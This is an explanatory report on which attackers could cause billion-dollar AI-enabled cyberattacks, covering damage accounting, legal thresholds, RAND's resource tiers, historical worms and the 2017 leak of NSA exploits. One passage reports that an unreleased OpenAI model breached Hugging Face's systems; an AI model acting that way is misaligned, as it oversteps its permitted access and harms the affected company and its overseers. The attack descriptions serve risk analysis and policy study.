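# Which attackers have the resources for billion-dollar AI-enabled cyberattacks

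## What is a billion-dollar cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Most do modest harm, but a very few have cost a billion dollars or more. Analysts have usually judged that only the best-resourced states, and perhaps a second tier of states, could destroy data on that scale. AI models that can find and exploit software flaws have made that judgement less certain. Whether it holds depends partly on what people mean by a billion-dollar attack, because the same incident can fall above or below the threshold according to whose losses they count.

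### The parts of an attack

Malware is software written to do harm on other people's computers. An attacker can install it by tricking a person, for example with a false invoice attached to an email, or by using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. Most vulnerabilities are accidental mistakes in design or programming. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to let an attacker enter, control or disrupt a computer, usually without the owner noticing.

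Finding flaws and writing exploits take different skills. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the leading AI models of late 2025 as strong at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. AI models then became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026.

When the maker of a piece of software (the vendor) learns of a vulnerability in it, it normally writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the vendor does not know about yet, so no patch exists. An n-day is one the vendor has known about for n days. N-days remain useful to attackers because the vendor needs time to write the patch and users take more time to install it. An attacker can therefore hit a million machines without a zero-day if enough owners are slow to update.

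The payload is the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's goal once the malware is inside a system. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands money for the key. In a wiper, the payload erases or overwrites data, so the victim can't pay to recover it. Ransomware also effectively destroys data if its author cannot or will not supply a working key.

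A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker does not have to break into each one separately. Many early worms travelled by email and spread only when somebody opened the attachment, but others need no help from the victim. Worms can cause very large losses because the number of victims can keep growing with little effort from the attacker after the first release.

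Halstead and Righetti focus on what they call data-damaging worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many systems. They exclude worms that only clog networks with traffic, as Melissa did in 1999, reasoning that recovery from those is probably quicker and easier. They also exclude worms that can change their own code after release, and attacks that break physical equipment. These exclusions matter because a billion-dollar attack could use a different kind of worm or no worm.

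### What the dollars count

The economic damage of an attack is the cost of the disruption to firms and consumers. Halstead and Righetti include lost revenue, reduced consumption, cleanup costs, and costs to insurers. (Anyone adding these together has to count an insured loss only once, at either the firm or the insurer.) Firms whose own computers were not attacked can also lose money. If an attack stops a carmaker's production, its suppliers cannot deliver their parts and its dealers have no cars to sell.

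Ransoms are a small part of the cost of a cyberattack. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists payments of $4.4 million by the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. More than fifty payments of $19 million would be needed to reach a billion dollars. Firms also lose money through interrupted business, recovery work, legal fees and damage to their reputations, whether or not they pay the ransom. According to Surnow, losses reach the billions when an attack breaches many firms at once and disrupts others downstream.

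GovAI's measure counts only economic damage. If a hospital loses its records, the measure includes the hospital's costs but not the harm to its patients' health. It also leaves out geopolitical effects. Stuxnet, the worm the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did fairly limited economic damage but may have mattered a great deal politically. In 2015 China's hack of the US Office of Personnel Management exposed security clearance data on millions of Americans, a loss with no obvious price. Halstead and Righetti leave such effects out because economic damage is easier to quantify and depends less on classified information. That seems a reasonable choice for a first estimate, but a ranking by dollar damage reflects only one kind of harm, and a serious act of espionage may rank very low.

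A firm's loss also differs from society's loss. Suppose an attack takes a retailer offline for a week and it misses $100 million of sales. If its customers buy $80 million worth of the same goods from competitors, the competitors have gained most of what the retailer lost. Even the other $20 million overstates the damage, since the retailer still has the unsold goods. Society's permanent loss is mostly the labour that went into recovery, any stock that spoiled, and any harm the delay caused to people who went without the goods.

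Theft raises the same problem in a purer form. Surnow reports that North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. For Bybit that was a loss of the full amount. In an account that covers everybody, most of it is a transfer, because the thieves now have the money. (Few people outside North Korea would want to enter that as a benefit, so a national account, or a moral one, will look different.)

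The data breach that Surnow describes at Equifax, a consumer credit firm, is a borderline case. It cost the company $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is at least $1.8 billion, well over the threshold. But the settlements transferred money to other people, so they count as a loss to society only to the extent that they match harm consumers suffered. The $1 billion for security bought better security, some of which Equifax arguably should have had already. The breach itself may well have destroyed less than $1 billion in value.

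A firm's own accounts can also understate the damage, because they leave out what its suppliers and customers lose. The understatement may be large when an attack spreads through a supply chain. Adding the fall in the firm's share price does not correct this, because the fall largely reflects investors' estimates of the same costs and would count them twice. The transfer problem is smaller for worms that destroy data than for theft, since nobody receives what the victim loses, although sales can still move to competitors whose systems kept running.

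### Why one billion

One billion dollars is a reference point mainly because a law uses it; the economics of cyberattacks don't change at that figure. California's *SB 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, regulates developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Frontier developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage that risk.

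Halstead and Righetti paraphrase this as a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, but the statute is narrower in two respects. First, it refers to property, "tangible or intangible", which could include data but does not plainly include lost sales. Second, its clause on cyberattacks applies to conduct by the model itself "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That clause would not obviously cover a criminal who used a model to help write a worm and then released it personally, however large the damage, yet this is the case GovAI's report is about.

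OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to track in its models, sets a much higher figure. The version of 15 April 2025 counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. Halstead and Righetti render this as more than $100 billion, which has become the usual shorthand, though the phrase literally suggests a higher figure. OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold and says its safety measures also address many lesser harms. No known cyberattack has come near this threshold. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 worm and plausibly the costliest cyberattack so far, caused about $10 billion in damage.

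OpenAI also uses the lower threshold, $1 billion of property damage or loss from a single incident, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document describes cyber risk more broadly than the Californian clause does, because it includes models that make it much easier for malicious people to mount large attacks. It also notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which serves a different purpose, is at least a hundred times higher.

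The higher one may not last. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two events as the background: OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

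Halstead and Righetti note that there is little consensus in AI governance on where such thresholds should lie, and do not try to settle the question. They use $1 billion as the threshold for the attacks they study, but ask their survey respondents about attacks of $10 billion or more.

### One event and a year of crime

All of these thresholds concern large discrete harms, and the Californian one specifies a "single incident". Headlines about the cost of cybercrime usually give a total for the year, which is very poorly known. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, another GovAI report, reviews 27 estimates of that total. Published figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, partly because the estimates include different things and partly because some use weak methods. Security vendors, who produce many of the best-known figures, also have a commercial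 reason to favour high ones.

The review then makes its own estimate from three sources. A UK government survey of businesses, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses and response costs. A US academic survey of individuals, similarly scaled up, gives about another $200 billion in direct losses. Worldwide spending on security adds around $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys of victims can include crimes that were never reported. The main weakness is the scaling, which assumes that losses elsewhere are similar to those of British firms and American individuals after adjusting for the size of each economy.

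If the yearly estimate of $500 billion is about right, cybercrime costs the world a billion dollars about every eighteen hours, without any single incident that would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. Much of the total is internet fraud, and a fifth is spending on prevention rather than damage from a particular attack. A large yearly total therefore doesn't mean that billion-dollar events are common.

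According to the same review, if AI made ordinary cybercrime 20% worse, the extra damage would be about $100 billion a year, enough to reach the thresholds that some companies use. The damage would be spread across many small losses, and the data are too patchy for anyone to detect the increase directly. Criminals could cause it by doing what they already do more efficiently. An attacker's resources have seemed to matter most for a single event that causes a billion dollars of damage.

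### Who could, and who would

Halstead and Righetti separate two probabilities that people often conflate when they talk about "the threat". Capability is the probability that an attacker of a given class could carry out the attack within a year if it chose to. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch the attack within a year if it could. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack from that class within a year, and multiplying that chance by the damage gives the expected annual damage. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year, even though no attack happens in four years out of five.

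An attacker can have either capability or willingness without the other. A government may be able to wipe data across a continent but have strong reasons not to. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that willingness, on this definition, tends to rise with the number of attackers in a class. Among a very large number of hobbyists, there is probably somebody who would release a destructive worm for fun. If no such worm appears, the most likely reason is that this person cannot build one. Who could cause a billion-dollar event is therefore primarily a question of capability, and analysts sort attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and infrastructure they can commit to a single operation.

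## How are attackers ranked by resources?

The five classes of attacker derive from a scale for ranking single operations. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for AI companies that want to protect their models from theft. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, so a thief who copies them can run the model. They did not design the scale for worms, and its original purpose explains some of its features.

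### Five levels of operation

RAND calls the scale operational capacity, or OC. Each level describes a team, and an operation belongs to the level whose team has roughly the same capability. The levels are cumulative, so anyone who can run an OC4 operation can also run an OC3 one.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and state support | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
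| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, including human intelligence | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
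| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | As OC4, plus access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

Each level's budget is a ceiling for one operation. The ceiling rises by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 from OC2 to OC3, 10 from OC3 to OC4, and 100 from OC4 to OC5. Stuxnet illustrates the top level. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of $1–2 billion for the whole operation, which included a good deal of human intelligence work and mock centrifuges for testing. The malware and its exploits probably cost only $3–20 million of that, in 2005 dollars, which is closer to an OC4 budget.

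RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. The scale combines an attacker's funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and access to the target into one number. This works well enough when these rise together, as they usually do, but less well for an attacker who has plenty of one and little of another.

RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 alongside criminal gangs because a company must invest about as much to defend itself against either, even though the employee may have almost no money and little hacking skill. For insiders, then, the level reflects the cost of defence rather than what the attacker spends. Halstead and Righetti leave insiders out of their version. This seems right for a worm that has to spread through thousands of organisations, since access to one of them usually helps little. An insider at a major software supplier might be an exception.

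RAND also asked experts how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each of 38 methods against a technology company with ordinary security. RAND puts the chance of finding and exploiting a single zero-day at 20–40% for OC2, 60–80% for OC3 and over 80% above that. The chance of getting access to zero-days "at scale" is only 20–40% for OC3 but 60–80% for OC4. Most of the methods that the experts judged feasible for states but not for OC3 have little to do with software. They include planting a job candidate, evading physical access controls and breaking in with weapons. Someone writing a worm needs none of these, so part of a state's advantage over a criminal gang is irrelevant to the attacks considered here. On the other hand, finding a zero-day that helps to breach one average company is much easier than finding one that works on millions of computers.

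Later papers still use the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged. Outside RAND, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the levels to label attack scenarios, such as OC3 ransomware and OC4 disruption of infrastructure.

### From operations to attackers

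An attacker can run many operations of different sizes, so Halstead and Righetti place each attacker in a threat actor class, TA1 to TA5, according to the highest OC level it can reach. A criminal group that can carry out an OC3 operation but not an OC4 one is a TA3 actor, even if most of its attacks are cheap and careless.

| Class | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
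| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
| TA4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| TA5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

The numbers come from GovAI's survey of about twenty respondents, most of them generalist forecasters, and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. There is no register of hobbyist hackers, and the estimate for TA2 alone spans a factor of ten. The TA5 figure is probably the most reliable, because respondents can more or less name the members.

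A TA5 state mostly runs cheap operations, because it has no reason to put 1,000 people on a target that ten could break into. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities. That rate is plausible. A hundred OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost up to $1 billion. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND, and Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of about 50,000 cyber staff in the department. Many of those people presumably defend networks, but the total is about five times the number needed for 100 OC4 operations.

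A ranking by budget per operation tends to understate states' advantage, because states have already paid for much of what an operation needs. RAND warns against judging an attack's feasibility by its full cost, since a state with existing tools and access pays only the marginal cost of using them again. A newcomer who spends the same amount on an operation gets much less.

The distinction between operation and attacker matters for the two famous worms of 2017. North Korea, a TA4 actor, released WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and Russia, a TA5 actor, released NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti note that neither attack was an OC4 or OC5 operation, so the fact that states launched them is weak evidence that a state's resources were necessary. But the attacks are not quite evidence that less would have been enough, because both worms used leaked exploits that the US National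 Security Agency (NSA) had paid to develop.

### Labour and money

Halstead and Righetti apply the budgets' growth factors to resources in general, but the number of people grows differently, with one, one, ten, 100 and 1,000 across the five levels. Comparing labour properly also requires numerical estimates for RAND's vague durations.

Suppose that everybody works on the operation full time, with 250 working days or 50 working weeks in a year, and that "several days" means five working days, "several weeks" five weeks, "several months" six months and "years" three years. The labour at each level is then:

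| Level | Person-years | Growth in labour | Growth in budget | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.02 | | | $50,000 |
| OC2 | 0.1 | 5 times | 10 times | $100,000 |
| OC3 | 5 | 50 times | 100 times | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | 20 times | 10 times | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 3,000 | 30 times | 100 times | $330,000 |

From OC3 to OC4, roughly the step from criminals to states, labour grows faster than budget. The budget grows 10 times, while the labour grows 13 to 40 times if "several months" means anywhere from three to nine months. A criminal group whose income rose tenfold could therefore afford an OC4 budget but still have far too few people. From OC4 to OC5, the budget grows faster. It grows 100 times, while the labour grows 20 to 50 times if "years" means two to five years.

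Only the OC5 budget in the last column would cover American pay. Halstead and Righetti use a 2024 salary of about $177,000 for an NSA hacker and multiply it by 1.4 to cover an employer's overheads. At that rate, 100 people cost about $25 million a year, two and a half times the OC4 budget. Either the budgets exclude salaries or RAND assumed lower-paid staff, but it's unclear from the definitions which. The difference is large in practice because hackers' wages vary so much between countries.

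### Older rankings

RAND was not the first to sort attackers into tiers, and two earlier American schemes show what a ranking by resources leaves out.

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, which sorts attackers into six tiers based mainly on what they can do with vulnerabilities. Attackers in the bottom two tiers exploit known flaws, and those in the middle two discover new ones. Those in the top two create vulnerabilities, for instance by tampering with a product while its manufacturer is designing or building it. The board expected this to take billions of dollars and years of work. Organised criminals with professional teams that find new flaws can share the fourth tier with states.

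The board's approach suits the question of AI fairly well. If a model lets a lone hacker discover and exploit zero-days, that hacker moves from the bottom pair of tiers to the middle pair, even if their place on a scale of people and money stays the same. But the board's tiers are little help in estimating how many such attackers there are likely to be, whereas budgets allow at least a rough guess.

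*Categorizing Threat* (2007), by Duggan and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, ranks attackers in a matrix of eight levels, of which level 1 is the most dangerous. The matrix has no column for money, but its columns for time, technical staff, knowledge and access overlap with RAND's factors. It also rates how determined an attacker is and how well it can keep its activities secret, and RAND's definitions include neither. Determination matters because a group that will accept prison or retaliation may attempt attacks that a richer but more cautious group would not. GovAI treats this separately, as willingness, which seems cleaner than including it in the ranking. Secrecy is harder to place because the need for it depends on the attack. A spy needs a great deal of it, while someone who writes a destructive worm needs it mainly until the release, and afterwards to avoid arrest.

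### Groups that fit badly

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, is unusually well documented because somebody leaked its internal chats in early 2022. The journalist Brian Krebs read them for his series *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* (2022) and found that the group's salaried staff varied from 65 to more than 100. They included coders, testers, administrators and recruiters, and many earned only $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis estimated in its *2022 Crypto Crime Report* that Conti extorted at least $180 million from victims in 2021.

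GovAI gives well-known criminal groups as its example of TA3, for which the benchmark is a team of ten people with $1 million. By headcount and money alone, Conti looks like a TA4 actor, because it had up to 100 people and $180 million a year. Paying a hundred staff $2,000 a month each would cost $2.4 million a year, well within an OC4 budget.

However, Conti spread its people over many victims at once, and because it depended on ransoms, it would have struggled to put everyone on one project for a year without income. It also lacked the state resources in RAND's definition of OC4. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but Halstead and Righetti point out that it arrested members of the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after the attack caused a diplomatic incident. This toleration is less reliable than legal protection and doesn't include the power to intercept communications.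 But intercepted communications are less useful for a worm attack than for espionage, so for a worm attack the largest criminal groups may be closer to TA4 than their ranking indicates.

NSO Group, an Israeli firm that sells spyware to governments, is even harder to rank. It had about 750 staff in 2021, many of them from Israeli intelligence. Halstead and Righetti call firms like it "plausibly TA3 or TA4", a wide range because the two benchmarks differ tenfold in both people and money. The 750 staff are the whole company, so NSO could put fewer people into any one operation. Their expertise probably matches that of a good state agency.

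Firms like NSO also make their customers harder to classify, because a government with no skilled hackers can buy an intrusion it could not have carried out alone. However, the vendor normally keeps the exploit code and lets the customer use the tool against only a limited number of devices, so the customer can spy more effectively but still cannot build a worm.

Contractors raise the opposite problem, because the state is the customer and already has skilled hackers of its own. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for China's security ministries. According to the department, i-Soon billed the ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Those prices are at the OC2 and OC3 levels, even though the state paying them is TA5. When i-Soon acted on request, it makes sense to count the company as part of the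 Chinese state. At other times it broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen to government bureaus, which looks more like the work of a TA3 group that prefers to sell to the Chinese government.

North Korea shows that money does little to determine which attackers rank at the top of the scale. RAND cites an allegation, originally from a defector's account in 2015, that the country spends $400–800 million a year on cyber operations. An OC5 operation that cost $1 billion over three years would take between 40% and 85% of that spending. North Korea's theft from Bybit in 2025 was worth more than the OC5 ceiling, although Halstead and Righetti note that it is unclear how much of the money the thieves will keep, and the regime has other uses for it. If North Korea belongs in TA4, as GovAI assumes, the reason must be that it lacks the expertise and the decades of accumulated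 access, which take much longer to acquire than money.

### One state, equal members

GovAI treats each state as a single actor, so all of China's military units, ministries and contractors count as one, whereas the usual practice in cybersecurity is to track separate hacking groups. This is a large simplification, since the Chinese military alone may have as many as 60,000 cyber personnel, according to a report cited by Halstead and Righetti. That would be enough to fill 600 OC4-sized teams.

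Treating each state as a single decision-maker is fairly harmless when assessing capability, since a government can pool what its agencies know. It is more doubtful when modeling decisions, because it leaves out cases such as a destructive worm that might come from a unit that exceeded its orders or an unsupervised contractor. Murray and colleagues make the number of attackers a separate factor in their risk models. Halstead and Righetti did not, but they write that in retrospect this might have been preferable.

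GovAI also assumes, for ease of analysis, that all members of a class are equally capable, so the US matches China and North Korea matches Iran. This assumption can greatly change the answer for the larger classes. Suppose experts give a randomly chosen TA3 group a 1% chance of being able to build a certain worm, and there are 500 such groups. If the groups are all alike, either all of them can build it or none can, so the chance that at least one can is 1%. If each group's ability is independent of the others', that chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

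The truth must lie in between, because all groups face the same defences, which makes their abilities correlate, but some are much better than others. The average is a poor guide to the best few, and one author is enough to create a worm. In its guidance, RAND instead tells readers to take each feasibility score as describing the member of the category most capable of that attack, though a note to the table refers to an arbitrary member.

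An attacker's rank can depend on the skill of its best members as well as its headcount. In a preliminary tally of the most powerful zero-day exploits found in attacks since 2020, Halstead and Righetti attribute them to the US and its allies, spyware firms, and Orange Tsai, a researcher who has won numerous hacking competitions. They also state that none came from a TA1 or TA2 actor. A lone professional is TA2 by headcount, so they must be ranking Orange Tsai higher for skill. RAND's wording allows this because an operation belongs to a level if it is "comparable to" the benchmark team, and an exceptional person can be comparable to ten ordinary professionals.

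But if skill can move an attacker up a class, the claim that TA2 actors cannot build such exploits becomes partly true by definition, because anyone who succeeds is no longer TA2. AI makes this problem worse. A hobbyist with a good enough model would count as TA3 or TA4, so the claim that hobbyists pose no threat would remain correct but useless. GovAI's hypothetical test of AI uplift, in which a quarter of TA2 actors learn to develop these exploits, makes sense only if they are still TA2 afterwards. For questions about AI, the classes have to describe an attacker's people and money, and what the attacker can do with them has to be assessed separately.

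## Who has launched mass attacks, and what did they cost?

There have been few enough very costly cyberattacks to review almost all of them. The most complete list is by Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who has written widely on cyber insurance. The version he published in 2024 in War on the Rocks, a defence and security magazine, covers 21 events since 1998, with total losses of $310.4 billion.

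To get onto the list, an event had to affect a significant number of companies, and some public source had to put the damage above $800 million. Johansmeyer did not define "significant" precisely. According to Halstead and Righetti, who asked him about it, more than ten companies would plausibly count and more than 25 definitely would.

Halstead and Righetti count 17 worms among the 21 attacks. Only four damaged data: ILOVEYOU in 2000, SirCam in 2001, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Most of the others clogged networks with traffic, sent spam, or used the infected machines to attack particular websites.

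### From individuals to states

The worms fall into three groups, separated by gaps in which no worm made the list.

| Years | Worms | Who released them | Worms that damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13 | Individuals in three cases and probably in five more; one hacker group; four unknown | ILOVEYOU, SirCam |
| 2007–2008 | 2 | Criminal groups | None |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | | |
| 2017 | 2 | North Korea and Russia | WannaCry, NotPetya |
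| 2018–2023 | 0 | | |

Individuals probably launched most of the early mass attacks, but Halstead and Righetti are confident about the attribution of only Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser. The only hacker group among these early attackers was the Indian Snakes, who released Yaha in a feud with Pakistani hackers.

ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers, though Calleja and colleagues (2018), whom Halstead and Righetti cite, estimate that it took only two person-weeks to write. Conficker, which a Ukrainian criminal group released in 2008, infected about 10 million machines, but its makers never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The worms of 2017 infected far fewer machines, about 230,000 for WannaCry and 670,000 for NotPetya, but were costly because of the damage they did to each one.

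Why did individuals disappear from the list? Halstead and Righetti's answer is that security improved, and in two specific ways.

One was email filtering. Ten of the thirteen early worms spread at least partly by email. Microsoft introduced a spam filter in 2003 and reported a year later that the filter stopped more than 90% of unwanted mail. Google now claims its own filters stop over 99.9%.

The other was patching. Several early worms got in through flaws that already had a patch. The patch was a month old for CodeRed, six months old for SQL Slammer and a year old for Klez. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms, and in 2004 it changed Windows XP's default settings to encourage patching. The share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

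This explanation fits the timing and the way the early worms worked. It also fits Calleja and colleagues' finding that the average effort behind a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018, although part of that increase may be because later malware does more. But Conficker spread to 10 million machines five years after regular patching began, so worms were still possible under the new defences, though harder to write.

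A rival explanation is that attackers lost interest. Criminals can now extort money from chosen victims, which is probably a better business than releasing a worm. That may explain the lack of criminal worms after 2008. It works less well for hobbyists, who mostly weren't after money, and there is no obvious reason why people who wanted to show off or cause trouble would have become rarer. The security explanation seems much more likely for them.

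### Why the dollar figures deserve little trust

Johansmeyer's 2024 dataset lists damage of $65 billion from SoBig, a 2003 spam-sending worm, and $67 billion from MyDoom, a 2004 worm. Each figure is more than six times Halstead and Righetti's estimate for NotPetya. They think both are far too high, and Johansmeyer warns that nobody can verify the estimates he collected.

Estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm range from $500 million to $30 billion within the record of a single congressional hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003). The low figure comes from Richard Pethia, director of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations respond to security incidents. In *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, he put the damage from SoBig.F, one variant of the worm, at over $500 million, citing *Business Week* and other media reports. Counting one variant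 rather than all of them may explain some of the gap, but it can hardly explain a sixtyfold difference.

Infection counts offer a rough check on damage estimates. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), an updated version of the dataset, puts damage from the email worm Mimail at $8.9 billion before adjusting for inflation. Halstead and Righetti found a count of about 21,000 infected machines. That implies more than $400,000 in damage per machine, from a worm that mainly attacked anti-spam websites. The same calculation for MyDoom gives about $76,000 per machine. The infection counts may well be too low, since some date from the first days of an outbreak, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make such figures reasonable.

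Many of the early estimates trace back to one security firm, Mi2g, which never published its method and had a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its data imply that the damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found 1.6-fold growth over the same years. If Mi2g's 1999 figure and the survey's growth rate are both right, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, rather than the $120 billion that Mi2g's data imply. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

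Johansmeyer disagrees about Mi2g and considers it one of the more credible sources. He even counts other experts' criticism of the firm as a sign of its credibility, which is an odd argument. In his first work, he also took the higher figure wherever sources conflicted. That was reasonable because he partly wanted to show that cyberattacks cost much less than natural disasters even by high estimates. All the events in the 2026 dataset come to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. But the highest estimate is the wrong one to use when deciding which attacks really passed a billion dollars.

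The more recent entries also depend on judgement. Johansmeyer added four events from 2023 and 2024: the attacks on MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK, and the CrowdStrike outage, which came from a faulty software update rather than an attack. In War on the Rocks, he put their combined cost at $8–10 billion. His article in The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, gives $5.7 billion, and the figures in *Rewriting History* add up to $5.3 billion. Stuxnet, which the earlier dataset listed at $2.9 billion, is missing from the 2026 table.

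These problems also affect the count of attacks, because a worm makes the list only if somebody has published a large enough damage figure. Melissa is listed at more than $1 billion, but its author admitted in a plea agreement to causing over $80 million, which would put it far below the threshold. If vendors exaggerated more in 2003 than they do now, the real decline in major worms is smaller than it appears. Halstead and Righetti write that they found no reason to think the bias changed over time, but their own evidence on Mi2g seems to be such a reason, since that firm supplied mainly early figures.

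Infection counts make it safe to conclude that individuals used to spread worms very widely and no longer do. ILOVEYOU, Klez, SirCam and Conficker each reached millions of machines, and no later worm on the list has done so. The claim that any of them caused a billion dollars of damage is much less certain.

### The leak of 2017

For a few weeks in 2017, an accident gave every attacker in the world free access to exploits that only a top intelligence agency had previously possessed. This was close to a natural experiment, because it changed one factor, access to exploits, and left the others roughly as they were.

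The most important of them was EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had developed by 2012, reportedly after nearly a year's work. It required no action by the victim and gave the attacker the highest level of control over the machine. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to it. These properties make it an "elite exploit" in Halstead and Righetti's terms, a category they restrict to exploits that work on more than 10 million systems. The NSA used it for espionage and counterterrorism for at least five years.

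Sometime before 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft early in 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploits on 14 April, when many users had still not installed the patch.

North Korea's WannaCry followed on 12 May. Its code had many errors, and the attackers could not tell which victims had paid the ransom. After about seven hours, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that the worm checked for a certain web address before encrypting anything. Registering that address, for a small fee, stopped most of the damage. Hutchins suspects from signs in the code that WannaCry got out earlier than its makers intended.

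Russia's NotPetya attack began on 27 June. It entered organisations through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and it displayed a ransom demand that was probably a ruse, since nobody could have decrypted the files. A Ukrainian official said that it wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine and many firms in Russia. The shipping company Maersk had the software on only one computer in its Ukrainian operation, but nearly lost all its data. One crucial backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

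Both governments had started work before the leak. Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry on 9 February 2017, but it had no means of spreading. Russia's hackers began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February, two months before the public did. North Korea's attack is therefore the clearer example of the leak's effect, because the leak provided the means of spreading that WannaCry had lacked, and the attack began four weeks later.

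Halstead and Righetti suggest two possible explanations. Perhaps Russia, North Korea or both had no exploits of this quality, so the leak removed the main technical obstacle. Or perhaps they had some but were saving them for espionage. An exploit loses most of its value once it is used in a worm, because the vendor discovers the flaw and patches it. Attackers had no such reason to hold back the leaked exploits, since a patch already existed.

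They don't choose between the two readings, but they think Russia could probably develop such exploits at the time and North Korea probably could not. The early version of WannaCry, which had no such exploit, fits that view, though a government saving its best exploits might also have left the worm without one until a less valuable exploit became available. On either reading, even states had few exploits of this kind.

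If AI made such exploits plentiful, the effect would depend on which explanation is right. If states lacked exploits, a new supply would enable some to attack that couldn't before. If states were hoarding them, it would mostly make already capable attackers less reluctant. Both effects could occur at once in different countries.

### Why no criminals or hobbyists?

The exploits were public, so a criminal group or a lone hacker could have used them just as North Korea did. Some of the many hobbyist hackers would presumably have wanted to cause that much damage, but neither they nor any criminal group launched such an attack. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all willing non-state attackers could not turn a ready-made exploit into a destructive worm in the time available. WannaCry's errors also suggest that the work beyond the exploit was difficult even for a state's hackers.

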